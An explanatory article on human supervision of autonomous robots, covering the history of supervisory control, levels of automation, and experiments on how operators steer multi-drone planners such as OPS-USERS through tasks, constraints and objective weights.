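# Human supervision of autonomous robots: dividing decisions between a person and an optimizer

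## What supervisory control is, and why the supervisor's input is scarce

In supervisory control, a person directs a machine intermittently while the machine controls its own motion from moment to moment. This person, the supervisor, sets goals for one or more robots, answers their queries and can step in when something goes wrong. Planetary rovers, undersea manipulators, delivery robots and driverless taxis all use some version of it. Supervisory control lies between teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot's motion directly from a distance, and full autonomy, in which the robot works without human direction.

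Sidewalk delivery robots are a convenient example because their decisions are small and easy to picture. In April 2026, two of them, apparently Serve Robotics machines, approached a group of emergency workers attending to a man in distress in Hollywood. Both stopped. One backed out after about half a minute, according to Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*. The other, for reasons that are unclear, stood less than a foot from the scene for about three minutes, until the responders had wheeled the man away on a stretcher.

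A robot at a blocked path can go round, wait, or ask a person. The choice falls to the optimizer, the planning software that compares possible plans and carries out the one with the best score. The scoring formula is the objective function, usually a weighted sum of several aims. An invented one, far simpler than any real robot's, shows the mechanism:

cost = T + w × R

Here T is the number of seconds lost, R is a score for the risk of a collision, and w is the weight an engineer chose beforehand to turn risk into seconds. The robot picks the option with the lowest cost. Suppose going round by the street takes 40 seconds and carries 3 units of risk, while waiting takes 180 seconds and carries none. With w at 50, going round has a cost of 190, which is more than the 180 for waiting, so the robot waits. If the engineer had set w to 40, going round by the same street would have a cost of 160,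 and the robot would go.

Asking a person means sending the supervisor a request, which is a question or a call for help. A request has no natural place in the formula above. The optimizer can compare it with the other two courses only if someone has assigned the supervisor's time a value in the same units as the delay and the risk, and has guessed how good the answer will be.

Serve Robotics says in its annual report for 2025 that its remote supervisors follow the fleet over mobile connections and video, and help at intersection crossings or when a robot cannot get through. The company also says that labour is the largest cost in delivery and that it designs its robots to reduce that cost. Its competitors are also trying to use less labour. Coco Robotics, which used to rely on remote human drivers, launched a self-driving model in February 2026, as Jones (2026) reported in *Coco's new delivery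 robot is hitting the streets*. Construction work and broken pavement still stop such robots, according to McClure (2026) in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, and supervisors then have to step in.

### Origins in space and under water

Supervisory control is about sixty years old and began as a way to work around slow communication. In the 1940s, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory had built the first modern remote manipulators so that workers could handle radioactive material from behind a wall. These arms copied the operator's hand movements immediately, but the copying broke down over longer distances. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown the problems that time delays cause, and that the lunar lander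 Surveyor then demonstrated them on a real mission. Sheridan did much of the work that followed.

An operator who sees the effect of each movement late, and who keeps correcting in the meantime, tends to overshoot. The safe strategy is to move a little, stop, wait for the picture to catch up, and move again. Sheridan's collaborator William Ferrell found that the time to finish a task under delay rises in a straight line with the number of these waits. Roughly, then,

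total time = T₀ + n × (d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, n the number of waits, d the round-trip delay of the signal and r the time the person needs to react. The German experiment ROTEX, which flew a remotely controlled arm on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, as Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), in *Telerobotics*, report. At that delay a task with twenty waits would lose more than two minutes to the signal alone.

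The distance to the moon is fixed, but an engineer can reduce n, the number of times the operator must wait. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a remote unit with its own computer, which could make limited decisions under supervision from home base. The operator would then wait once per instruction instead of once per movement. In the MIT simulation reported in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), an operator called up a series of automatic programs at the remote site. The results suggested some advantage for this mode on tasks that were hard to control by hand. The finding was modest, but it pointed to a use for supervision beyond the delay problem.

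Undersea work developed that second use. Human divers were reaching their depth limits, the water was often too murky for a camera, and many jobs differed each time, so fixed automation was no help. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the whole problem and contains the best-known scale of automation. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) describes a working system built in a companion project.

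One SUPERMAN program took a nut off a bolt. The operator first guided the arm onto the nut and recorded the position. The program then closed the grip with a set force, turned the hand half a circle and pulled. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the program pushed the arm back, opened the jaws and started another turn. If the resistance stayed below that level, the nut was free and the program returned control to the operator. The operator could also interrupt at any point by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. The force test matters for the definition of supervisory control because it closes the control loop at the arm and doesn't depend on a timely signal from the operator.

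Brooks and Sheridan found that supervisory control beat most kinds of manual control even without a communication delay. The exception was a master-slave arm with force feedback, in which the operator moves one arm, a second arm copies it, and the operator feels the forces that the second arm meets. Sheridan writes that supervision can help without a delay because the machine sometimes has to react faster than a distant person can to avoid a collision or a dropped object. This reason applies equally to distant robots and to nearby ones on a good mobile network.

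SUPERMAN had no optimizer and followed steps and if-then rules that its operator had laid down. A delivery robot compares plans that nobody wrote out in advance, so its supervisor has to give it aims and limits instead. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay surveying the field up to 1985, Sheridan (2020) describes six stages of development, from hands-on control of the physical task to one person supervising several machines at once. Real systems rarely fit a single stage. Fong treats the range from manual to supervisory control as a sliding scale. Niemeyer and colleagues place shared control between the two and note that working systems often combine parts of all three.

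### Who moves first

Designers can divide a single decision between robot and supervisor in four main ways, which differ in who acts first and in what happens if the supervisor does not respond.

Under approval, the robot proposes a plan and does nothing until the supervisor accepts it. The robot on the blocked sidewalk would ask whether to go around by the street and wait for a yes. Silence counts as a no, and every decision requires some of the supervisor's attention.

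Under veto, the robot announces the same plan, waits a few seconds, and proceeds unless the supervisor objects. This takes less of the supervisor's time, but a supervisor who is busy with another robot during those seconds in effect approves a plan they never looked at.

In the request arrangement, the robot acts alone and calls the supervisor only when its rules require it. The supervisor spends time only on the cases the robot flags, so the arrangement depends on the robot detecting its own problems. For example, a robot whose sensors register a glass wall as open space would not detect the obstacle, so it would not call for help.

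In the watch arrangement, the supervisor follows the robot on a screen and steps in without being asked. Stepping in, whether asked or not, is called an intervention. The supervisor can catch the glass wall, but only if they are looking at the right robot at the right moment. Watching also takes constant attention, even during the long stretches when nothing happens.

One service can combine several of these. Serve's supervisors watch by video and take requests from stuck robots. Their help at crossings counts as approval if the robot waits at the kerb until a person clears it to go.

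Engineers and policymakers often describe the same choices with three phrases. A person "in the loop" usually has to act before the machine can, as in approval. A person "on the loop" can stop or correct a machine that would otherwise carry on, as in veto and watch. A person "out of the loop" has no part in the decision, or learns of it too late to change it. The request arrangement fits none of these phrases well, because the supervisor is out of the loop until a request arrives and in the loop afterwards.

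Usage also varies a good deal. Niemeyer and colleagues apply "human-in-the-loop" to all of telerobotics, including the Mars rovers, although a rover pursues its goal for long periods on its own. Serve Robotics writes that its robots can operate "without humans in the loop" for periods of time within their intended environments, although the same report describes remote supervisors monitoring the fleet. The website Robotics Through Science Fiction says that roboticists use "human supervisory control" for any involvement of a person. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "human in the loop" alone what a machine does when the person gives no input.

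### What an answer costs

First, human input takes attention away from other work. Serve had more than 2,000 robots at the end of 2025. If each robot on the street needed its own driver, a human courier would probably be cheaper. Serve's case for its technology is that one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. That works only while most of the robots need no help, because a supervisor who is helping one robot is unavailable to the rest.

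Robots can get some of the help they need from passers-by instead of the supervisor. *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (Axios, 2026) describes a talking prototype from Serve that asks pedestrians to press the crossing button for it. This spares the supervisor but takes up the pedestrian's attention, and not everyone is glad to help. Futurism reports that the man who filmed the Hollywood standoff had already drawn a large audience with a video of himself berating a delivery robot that had asked him to press the button.

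Delay is a separate problem. It includes the time the signal takes to travel and the time the person takes to look, understand and decide. Niemeyer and colleagues give a travel time of several minutes for Mars, but only about 20 milliseconds for a German experiment that linked a ground station directly to an arm on the International Space Station. That was short enough for the operator to feel the forces on the arm. A remote driver who is already watching the video usually needs only seconds to respond. The human part takes far longer for a Mars rover, because the team on Earth has commonly planned about a day of activity at a time.

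Serve's current robots reach 11 miles per hour, or about five metres per second. If three seconds pass between a hazard appearing and the supervisor's command taking effect, a robot at that speed travels nearly fifteen metres. The robot therefore has to handle emergency braking itself, and a supervisor can help only with decisions that can wait for an answer.

Human supervisors also make mistakes. On 24 March 2026 a Coco robot in Chicago crashed into a glass bus shelter. The company said, in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), that dull light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect and that a remote operator had then chosen to steer round a post by going through the shelter. The operator's mistake may have been linked to the robot's difficulty, because a remote operator sees the street through the robot's cameras, and whatever hides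 the glass from the robot can hide it from the person too.

Coco called this its first incident of the kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. The mileage gives a sense of scale, but calculating an error rate for supervisors would require a count of all the decisions operators made and of the bad ones, including those that did no damage. The case also doesn't show that software would have done better. Two days earlier, a Serve robot had gone through another Chicago shelter after three of its sensors simultaneously failed to detect the glass.

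### What the optimizer lacks and what the person lacks

Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to take a robot through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. Serve's fix illustrates the main weakness of an optimizer, which is that it scores only what its designers have made measurable. The robots can now respond to shelters every time, but someone first had to notice that shelters mattered, which in this case happened only after a crash.

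The Hollywood scene is harder to fix that way. A formula that counts only delay and collision risk may rate standing still beside a group of paramedics as a good plan, since the robot touches nobody. The man filming saw the problem at once and remarked that he would be arrested if he stood that close. Designers could add terms for emergency scenes, funerals and street fights, but the list would still not cover every situation.

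Sheridan put the general point in terms of utility, the economists' word for a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. A computer that ranks options needs a utility function, and the person supplies the goals and the standards of what is good. He already saw artificial intelligence encroaching on the planning role, and he thought that judging value might be the last role left to people. But he noted that psychologists had cast doubt on classical utility theory as a way of deciding what is good. The supervisor may know that the robot should back away from the stretcher but be unable to say how many seconds of delay that is worth.

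A person calculates more slowly and less exactly than an optimizer. An optimizer can compare the distances and clearances of many routes past an obstacle, then repeat the comparison a moment later when a pedestrian moves. A supervisor watching video would struggle to judge whether the robot fits through the gap. Sheridan notes that operators of remote arms easily lose track of where the arms are and how fast they are moving, because video gives them no peripheral vision and a poor sense of depth. He also cites simple tracking experiments which suggest that one person has great difficulty controlling several independent tasks at once.

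The supervisor is slow, sometimes wrong, and shared among many robots, but is the only one who can recognize when a plan with a good score is a bad idea. A fleet can generate far more questions than one person can answer, so someone has to determine in advance which decisions need the supervisor's attention.

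## Which decisions go to the person and which to the optimizer

Engineers have looked for general rules for dividing work between people and machines since the middle of the twentieth century, a problem they call function allocation. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues gave an early and influential answer by comparing people and machines one ability at a time and listing what each did better. Engineers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

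*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) includes a typical list of what machines and people each do better. In it, machines surpass people in speed, strength, consistency and exact recall, while people are better at recognizing patterns, coping with variation and reasoning from particular cases to general ones.

Fitts's group warned that the method was limited. The entries go out of date. Clare's example rates machines poor at recognizing patterns, but software can now recognize many kinds of picture well. A list of strengths also gives no guidance when both sides are good at a task or both are bad at it. Price, who defended the lists as a rough aid to design, responded with a chart that plots how well a person would do a task against how well a machine would. In some regions, one side is clearly better or the other is too poor to consider.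 In another, the two are about equal, and in the last, neither is good enough. Price held that no formula could settle the allocation, so designers had to use expert judgement and tests, and revisit the division as the design developed.

### Scales of automation

Fitts's list assigns each task entirely to either the person or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten steps, from doing everything by hand to leaving everything to the computer. Clare reproduces a later wording of the scale, which runs roughly as follows.

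| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
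| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Level 5 is the approval arrangement, and level 6 is the veto arrangement. In the request arrangement, the robot runs at level 7 or above until it calls for help, and then at a much lower level.

A single number can also hide differences within one task. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed setting the level separately for four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a course of action and carrying it out. A delivery robot at a crossing might collect camera images and measure the speed of approaching cars without help, wait for a supervisor to approve the moment to cross, and then drive across on its own. That robot would be at level 5 for choosing the action and at a high level for the other three stages.

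### Whether work divides so neatly

Sheridan came to think that both the lists and his own scale were too narrow. According to Clare, he complained that many decision-makers were slow to see that a person and a machine can share a task. A designer who splits a task into four stages has smaller pieces to work with, but still treats them as pieces that can be assigned independently.

That assumption is doubtful because every division of decisions gives the supervisor new work that none of the ten levels includes. A supervisor who hands over a step still needs to know what the machine did, whether to trust the result, and what the machine's current settings are.

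Experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory suggest that automating related steps to different degrees can hurt performance. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a simulation in which participants assigned new imaging tasks to several drones and then changed the drones' routes to fit. The experimenters set the automation of each step to low or high. On average, participants finished both steps faster when the two settings were similar. Because the workload was light, the researchers ran a harder version, and participants again did better on several tasks with similar settings. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the result to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. In an earlier test with the same simulator, participants took longer to route the drones when automation was high, because they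 spent time checking an aid that they knew to be imperfect.

These experiments varied the level from task to task, so they don't directly test the four-stage proposal. But a designer who chooses the level for each stage separately could easily produce the kind of mixture that slowed these participants down.

Defenders of the scales have responded by making them more flexible. Under adjustable autonomy the person changes the level during the mission, and under adaptive automation the computer changes it, usually to keep the person from being overloaded or bored. This addresses the objection that a fixed level can't suit every moment, but it doesn't reduce mode errors and may add to them, because the person has more settings to track.

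Another approach describes how the person and the automation share a decision, instead of assigning the task to one of them. The Human-Automation Collaboration Taxonomy, which Clare uses, distinguishes three roles. A moderator keeps the decision process moving, a generator produces possible solutions, and a decider makes the final choice. Each role gets a score from −2, where the automation fills it alone, to 2, where the person does. Clare scored a system called OPS-USERS at 2 for moderator, −1 for generator and 1 for decider. The supervisor chooses when to look at a new plan, the software does most of the planning, and the supervisor makes the final choice. The scores don't measure how much effort this sharing takes, and finding that out requires testing the system with people.

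### One supervisor and four vehicles

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Aurora Flight Sciences developed the Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance (OPS-USERS). A UxV is an unmanned vehicle of any type. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a version in which one person directs a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The mission is to find moving targets, track those that are hostile or unidentified, and destroy the hostile ones. At the start, nobody knows how many targets there are or where they are.

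The supervisor decides what the team should try to achieve. When a vehicle finds a target, the supervisor looks at the image, classifies the target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a priority. The supervisor can also order a search of a particular area and choose which tasks belong in the plan. Weapons can fire only with the supervisor's approval.

The optimizer chooses which vehicle does each task, in what order and by what route. It also calculates when a vehicle should return to a known target, based on how fast the uncertainty about the target's position is growing. It handles all refuelling, because the designers wanted to spare the supervisor that chore.

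OPS-USERS spans several levels of the ten-level scale. Classifying a target is close to level 1, the task list is at level 5, and refuelling is somewhere above level 6.

Planning has two layers. A planner at the ground station proposes a list of tasks, which the supervisor must approve before it goes to the vehicles. A screen shows the current and proposed schedules side by side as coloured shapes, and a fuller shape means a better plan. The supervisor can drag a left-out task into the proposal to see what would happen. The task pops back out if the vehicles lack the time or fuel for it, or if it would displace something more important. Once the supervisor has approved a list, the vehicles divide it up among themselves. They can later swap tasks without the supervisor's approval, and they carry on with the last approved plan if the radio link to the ground fails.

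Searching shows best why this optimizer needs a person. The software divides the map into cells and keeps, for each, a probability p that it contains an undiscovered target. When a vehicle has observed a fraction f of a cell, the software updates the value:

new p = p × (1 − f)

If a cell has a 20% chance of hiding a target and the vehicle sees half of it, the chance drops to 10%. Between observations the software spreads probability into neighbouring cells, because the targets may have moved. A vehicle with time to spare takes the path with the greatest total probability of revealing something new.

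The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, and the vehicles recalculate once a second, so the designers limited each path to four waypoints. A promising area beyond the fourth waypoint adds nothing to a path's score, so a vehicle can keep searching mediocre cells nearby while a distant corner of the map goes unsearched. A supervisor who notices this can right-click on the corner to create a search task, which the vehicles then have to fit into their schedules.

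### How the vehicles divide the tasks

The vehicles use a kind of auction called the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. The algorithm alternates between two phases until the bids stop changing.

In the first phase, each vehicle builds an ordered list of tasks, its bundle. For every task on offer it calculates

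bid = score of its plan with the task − score of its plan without it

using the best place for the task in its order of visits. It adds the task with the largest gain, recalculates the others in the light of that choice, and adds the next. It leaves out any task for which another vehicle has already announced a higher bid.

In the second phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange their bids, and each disputed task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task also drops every task it added to its bundle afterwards. Its bids for those later tasks are no longer correct, because it calculated them assuming it would also do the lost task.

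In an invented example, two drones patrol a straight coast at one kilometre per minute, with drone A at kilometre 20 and drone B at kilometre 35. They have three places to search: west (kilometre 0), centre (kilometre 30) and east (kilometre 65). Each search earns 100 points minus one for every minute before the drone arrives. Searching takes no time, and each drone can hold at most two tasks.

Drone A is ten minutes from the centre, so it bids 90 for it. It could then turn back and reach the west after 40 minutes in total, so it bids 60 for the west. Drone B is closer to the centre and bids 95. It could then reach the west after 35 minutes in total or the east after 40, so it adds the west with a bid of 65.

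| Round | Bids from A | Bids from B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre 90, west 60 | centre 95, west 65 | B takes both |
| 2 | west 80, east 15 | centre 95, west 65 | A takes west and east, B keeps centre |
| 3 | west 80, east 15 | centre 95, east 60 | A keeps west, B has centre and east |

After losing the centre, drone A can fly straight to the west in 20 minutes. Its bid for the west rises from 60 to 80, which wins the task back. B then has room for the east, which it can reach far sooner than A. No further bid would change anything, so the auction ends.

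The total is 235 points, the most that any division of these three tasks can earn. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best division in general, because each vehicle picks its tasks one at a time and never compares complete divisions. It does guarantee that no two vehicles end up with the same task, provided messages can get from any vehicle to any other. In Cummings and colleagues' experiment, it could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second.

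The example works because no task depends on another. In many missions, some tasks depend on others. For example, a strike may be worthless unless a second vehicle is there to confirm the result. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues extended the algorithm to tasks whose value depends on whether or when a vehicle does another task.

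### The replanning experiment

Cummings and colleagues asked whether a person who steers this optimizer gets better results than one who simply accepts its proposals. Participants trained for about half an hour, then ran three ten-minute simulated missions. Whenever the software had a better schedule to offer, a button turned green and a sound played. The software could produce an improved schedule about every ten seconds, but the experimenters limited the prompts to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission.

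The main analysis covers nine participants whom the researchers call collaborators. They looked at the proposed plans when prompted and changed about 30% of them. For comparison, another person played a perfectly obedient operator in 27 missions, nine at each interval. This operator opened the comparison screen at every prompt, accepted the plan unchanged and never added a search task unprompted. The behaviour was deliberate, but it resembles an extreme form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough.

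The collaborators' teams searched up to 30% more of the map. Their advantage was clear at the 30-second and 45-second intervals but no longer statistically significant at 120 seconds. They also found up to 50% more targets, and this advantage stayed above 20% at every interval.

For tracking, by contrast, the researchers detected no improvement from human input. The software kept known targets in view between 79% and 99% of the time. The collaborators also did not destroy more hostile targets than the obedient operator. They were busy for 44% of the mission on average, not counting time spent just watching, well under the 70% at which earlier research had found performance falling off.

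The results seem to fit a list like Fitts's fairly well. People helped with the open-ended task of deciding where to search, but did not improve the rapid calculation of which robot should track which target. Cummings and colleagues conclude that the division is less clear-cut, because searching went best when people and software worked together. They recommend sharing the search, leaving tracking to the software and keeping identification with the person.

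### What the 50% compares

The experiment compares two ways of using a person. It has no condition without one, because OPS-USERS can't identify targets or release weapons by itself, so even the obedient operator had to do both. The equal number of destroyed targets therefore means only that changing the plans didn't help destroy more of them, and gives no reason to take the supervisor out of that task.

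The obedient operator never altered a plan or sent a vehicle to search somewhere new, whereas the collaborators could do both. Given the four-waypoint limit, the extra searches may account for much of the gain, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of altering plans. It would have helped to test an operator who accepted every plan but ordered a search wherever the map had gone longest without one. If that operator had done nearly as well as the collaborators, a simple rule could have replaced much of their judgement.

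The obedient operator searched more area as the interval between replans grew longer. Cummings and colleagues think this is because the vehicles search when they have no other task, and with fewer replans, new tracking and attack tasks reach them later. Some of the 30% advantage in area searched therefore reflects how badly the optimizer did when it had to replan often, and an engineer could recover that part by replanning less. The number of targets found is better evidence for human judgement, since that gap didn't close as the interval grew.

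The choice of participants is a bigger problem. The experiment had 31 participants, whom the researchers afterwards grouped by behaviour using a statistical method. They kept only the group of nine for the comparison because it had performed significantly better than the other 22. This is a reasonable way to find out what a good supervisor can add, but it doesn't show what an employer can expect from the next person hired. "Up to 50%" is also the largest of the differences at the three intervals.

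### What the other participants did

The 22 people had received the same instructions. Some, whom the researchers call dissenters, essentially ignored the prompts, and the rest followed them only some of the time.

Participants could open the comparison screen whenever they liked, even without a prompt. In the companion paper, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that people who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans of their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft. People with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and performed better.

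For these participants, the power to intervene may have helped little or even done harm. An operator who clicks "accept" every time lets the optimizer's plan run without interruption. An average participant might have outperformed that operator by far less than 50%, and some might have done worse.

OPS-USERS is meant for a soldier with a laptop in the field, but none of the nine collaborators had military experience, and participants who did tended to view unmanned vehicles negatively. The group with the best results was therefore the least like the system's intended users. Training might change that, though the half hour participants received evidently did not.

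One way to deal with people who ignore the prompts is to let them choose the timing. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people had a dial that set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, and an option to turn the prompts off. Participants used the dial in 54 of 87 missions but stayed close to its starting setting. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when the mission began at 30, 45 when it began at 45, and about 93 when it began at 120.

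Missions that began with more frequent prompts also produced significantly worse results, even though participants could have slowed the prompts immediately. The designer formally let the supervisor decide the timing, but still made a good part of that decision by setting the default.

### How far the result carries over to newer planners

Some of the division in OPS-USERS reflects what computers could do around 2010. The vehicles planned four waypoints ahead because computing a longer plan would have taken too long. A planner that looks further ahead would find distant unsearched areas without help, which should reduce the supervisor's advantage in searching. The person identified targets partly because automatic target recognition was still poor, a reason that may no longer apply as recognition improves.

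Planners built on language models could change which decisions go to the person. Participants in the experiment received chat messages that changed the priority of targets, and they had to read each message and enter the change. A language model could update the priorities directly from the messages. Whether this would improve the mission depends on how often the model misread a message and whether anyone noticed. Finding out would take a trial with real supervisors.

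Approval of weapons belongs with the supervisor for a different reason. Cummings and colleagues note that the decision can have grave consequences, and someone has to answer for it. That remains true even if the software improves. A designer reviewing an old division of work therefore needs to know why each decision was assigned as it was. New test results can justify reassigning a decision that was given to people because they were better at it, but not one that was given to them because someone has to be responsible.

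The division of decisions also need not be fixed when the system is built. In 2025, Guillet, Grand and Lesire presented a version of the bundle algorithm in which one bidder in the auction can bid on behalf of another. The supervisor of OPS-USERS can ask for a search but can't choose which vehicle does it. With bidding on behalf of others, the same auction can support anything from vehicles that settle everything among themselves to a person who assigns every task. Guillet and colleagues tested the method in simulated allocation problems and report that it kept the original's solution quality and its ability to reach agreement. These results show that the software can cope with the extra freedom, but it is less certain that people can, because some participants in OPS-USERS repeatedly forced the system to replan.

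None of these changes would have addressed a complaint from some of those participants. According to Clare, about 35% of them were frustrated with the automated planner, and one wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". They could add tasks and reject plans, but they couldn't change how the optimizer weighed one aim against another. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, later took up this problem.

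## How the supervisor tells the optimizer what to aim for

An objective function only approximates what people want from a plan. Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001), in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, give the example of a manager who draws up a monthly work schedule. She probably can't tell a computer everything she has learned about good and bad schedules, so the schedule that scores best can still conflict with what she knows. A supervisor of robots has the same difficulty and less time. The supervisor can steer an optimizer in several ways without making each choice by hand, and these differ in how much the supervisor must specify.

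### Tasks, constraints and plays

The simplest way to direct the optimizer is to change its task list. Supervisors of OPS-USERS do this when they order a search, specifying only the place. But the planner may leave the task out, and the supervisor can't see the formula behind that decision. One participant in the experiment by Clare and colleagues complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle.

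A constraint rules out some plans altogether. *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) describes software in which a person marks each item in a plan, such as a stop on a delivery route, as high, medium or low mobility. The software may move high-mobility items freely, but it may move medium-mobility items only to make way for high-mobility ones, and it may not move low-mobility items.

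A few marks can greatly shrink the search. Suppose a route has seven stops in a row, which allows 5,040 orders, and the software can only swap neighbouring stops. If the person locks the third stop, the first two and the last four can only be reordered within their own groups, which leaves 2 × 24 = 48 orders. If the person also marks two neighbouring stops among the last four as medium, those two keep their relative order, and 24 orders remain. Klau and colleagues, who devised this example, count 12, apparently leaving out the two possible orders of the first pair.

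The person needs no numbers for this, only a sense of which parts of the plan are already good. If that sense is wrong, the lock may keep the software from finding the best plan. Scott and colleagues tested three people, each with at least eight hours' practice, on delivery problems with 100 customers. The participants could pick out promising parts of the schedule and manage how much computing time to spend on each. The researchers caution that beating an unfocused search doesn't prove that people beat software, because a program might learn to set the same marks. In *Human-Guided Tabu Search*, Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2002) ran a larger set of user experiments on four kinds of problem and found that guidance also improved a stronger search method.

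With a play, the supervisor calls up a prepared routine, as a sports team does. Miller and colleagues built a system called Playbook that grouped common tasks of unmanned vehicles into templates. The supervisor picks a template and leaves the rest to the automation. This is quick and worked in an experiment, but Clare and colleagues think it may be too limiting for missions that change in unforeseen ways.

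### Changing the weights

Adding tasks, locking stops and calling plays all leave the objective function as it is. A supervisor can also change the function itself. With any number of aims, and with a high score counting as good, the weighted sum is

score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + wₙ × aₙ

where each a is how well the plan does on one aim, here from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of that aim.

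Suppose a team of drones can choose between two plans. In one, the drones spread out to search new ground. In the other, they stay close to targets they have already found. The weight on searching is fixed at 1, and the weight on tracking varies.

| Plan | Searching | Tracking | Score with tracking at 0.05 | Score with tracking at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.815 | 1.1 |
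| Stay close | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.345 | 1.2 |

As with the delivery robot at the blocked path, changing one weight reverses the choice, in this case when the tracking weight passes about 0.83. A supervisor who raises it from 0.05 to 0.8 sees no change and may conclude that the control does nothing, but raising it slightly more sends the whole team somewhere else. Weights are harder for a person to set than tasks, because each aim needs a number on a scale that has no everyday meaning.

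### Five aims and three interfaces

Clare and colleagues split 30 people into three groups of ten and gave each group a different version of the OPS-USERS planner. One group had a fixed objective function. Another could select one of five aims at a time, and the third could select any combination. The aims were covering new ground, carrying out the search and loiter tasks the supervisor created, tracking known targets, destroying hostile targets, and saving fuel.

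An aim had a weight of 1 if selected and 0.05 if not, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the software would never plan an attack without being asked. The researchers offered only on and off settings because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

Each participant flew two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. The first of the changing orders was to search widely and destroy nothing, and the last was to destroy every hostile target.

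The three groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed, but they did differ in situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. The researchers measured it by asking questions during the mission and by checking whether participants relabelled unknown targets when new intelligence came in. People who could combine aims answered the questions more accurately than the single-aim group. They also answered more accurately than the fixed group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups with adjustable aims relabelled targets more accurately than the fixed group.

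Users who could select only one aim at a time changed the objective function 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 times for users who could combine aims. At one point the orders ranked tracking first, then fuel, then destroying hostile targets. Someone limited to one aim has to keep switching to serve all three, which helps explain the gap. The restriction helped when the orders named one overriding goal, since single-aim users found the most targets in the first five minutes of searching.

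Three participants destroyed a target when the orders forbade it, and all three were in the single-aim group. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching probably raised the chance of error, though they also mention inexperience and poor training as possible causes. If three rule-breakers fell at random among 30 participants, all three would land in the same group about 9% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against the single-aim design.

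### Confidence without better results

People who could combine aims rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other two groups did, but their results were about the same. They were also no more satisfied with the plans, so their confidence probably did not come from better plans.

It probably came from getting the planner to do what they intended with less effort. Each participant used only one version, so they couldn't compare results across versions, but they could notice whether the planner responded to their requests. Single-aim users had to try one setting after another, and four of the ten complained in writing about being limited to one aim.

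Performance may have stayed level because the fixed group could largely follow orders without adjustable weights. They could create search tasks, choose which tasks entered the plan and withhold approval for an attack. The fixed formula also rewarded completing high-priority tasks, which was close to the measure of mission performance. With ten people in each group, a modest difference could also have gone undetected.

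All three groups found more targets in the mission with changing orders, 11% more overall. Clare and colleagues suggest that repeated reminders of the goals may have helped. If so, a well-timed message might improve performance as much as a new control. They also leave open whether a better fixed formula could have matched the results people got by adjusting the weights.

The ratings still matter because supervisors who distrust a planner may work against it. One participant who used the combination version wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". But a designer who chose an interface by asking users how well they had done would be measuring their sense of control rather than their performance.

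### When people's plans score worse

Forest and colleagues found a larger gap between ratings and scores in an earlier experiment, which Clare and colleagues summarise. Six people planned drone missions against known targets before take-off, with up to 15 minutes for the whole process. In some versions they could change the weights of five factors: the value of the targets, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to maximize target value and minimize time.

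A version in which people could not change the weights produced the best plans by those two measures. Participants still rated the version that gave them the most control highest, and they trusted its plans more.

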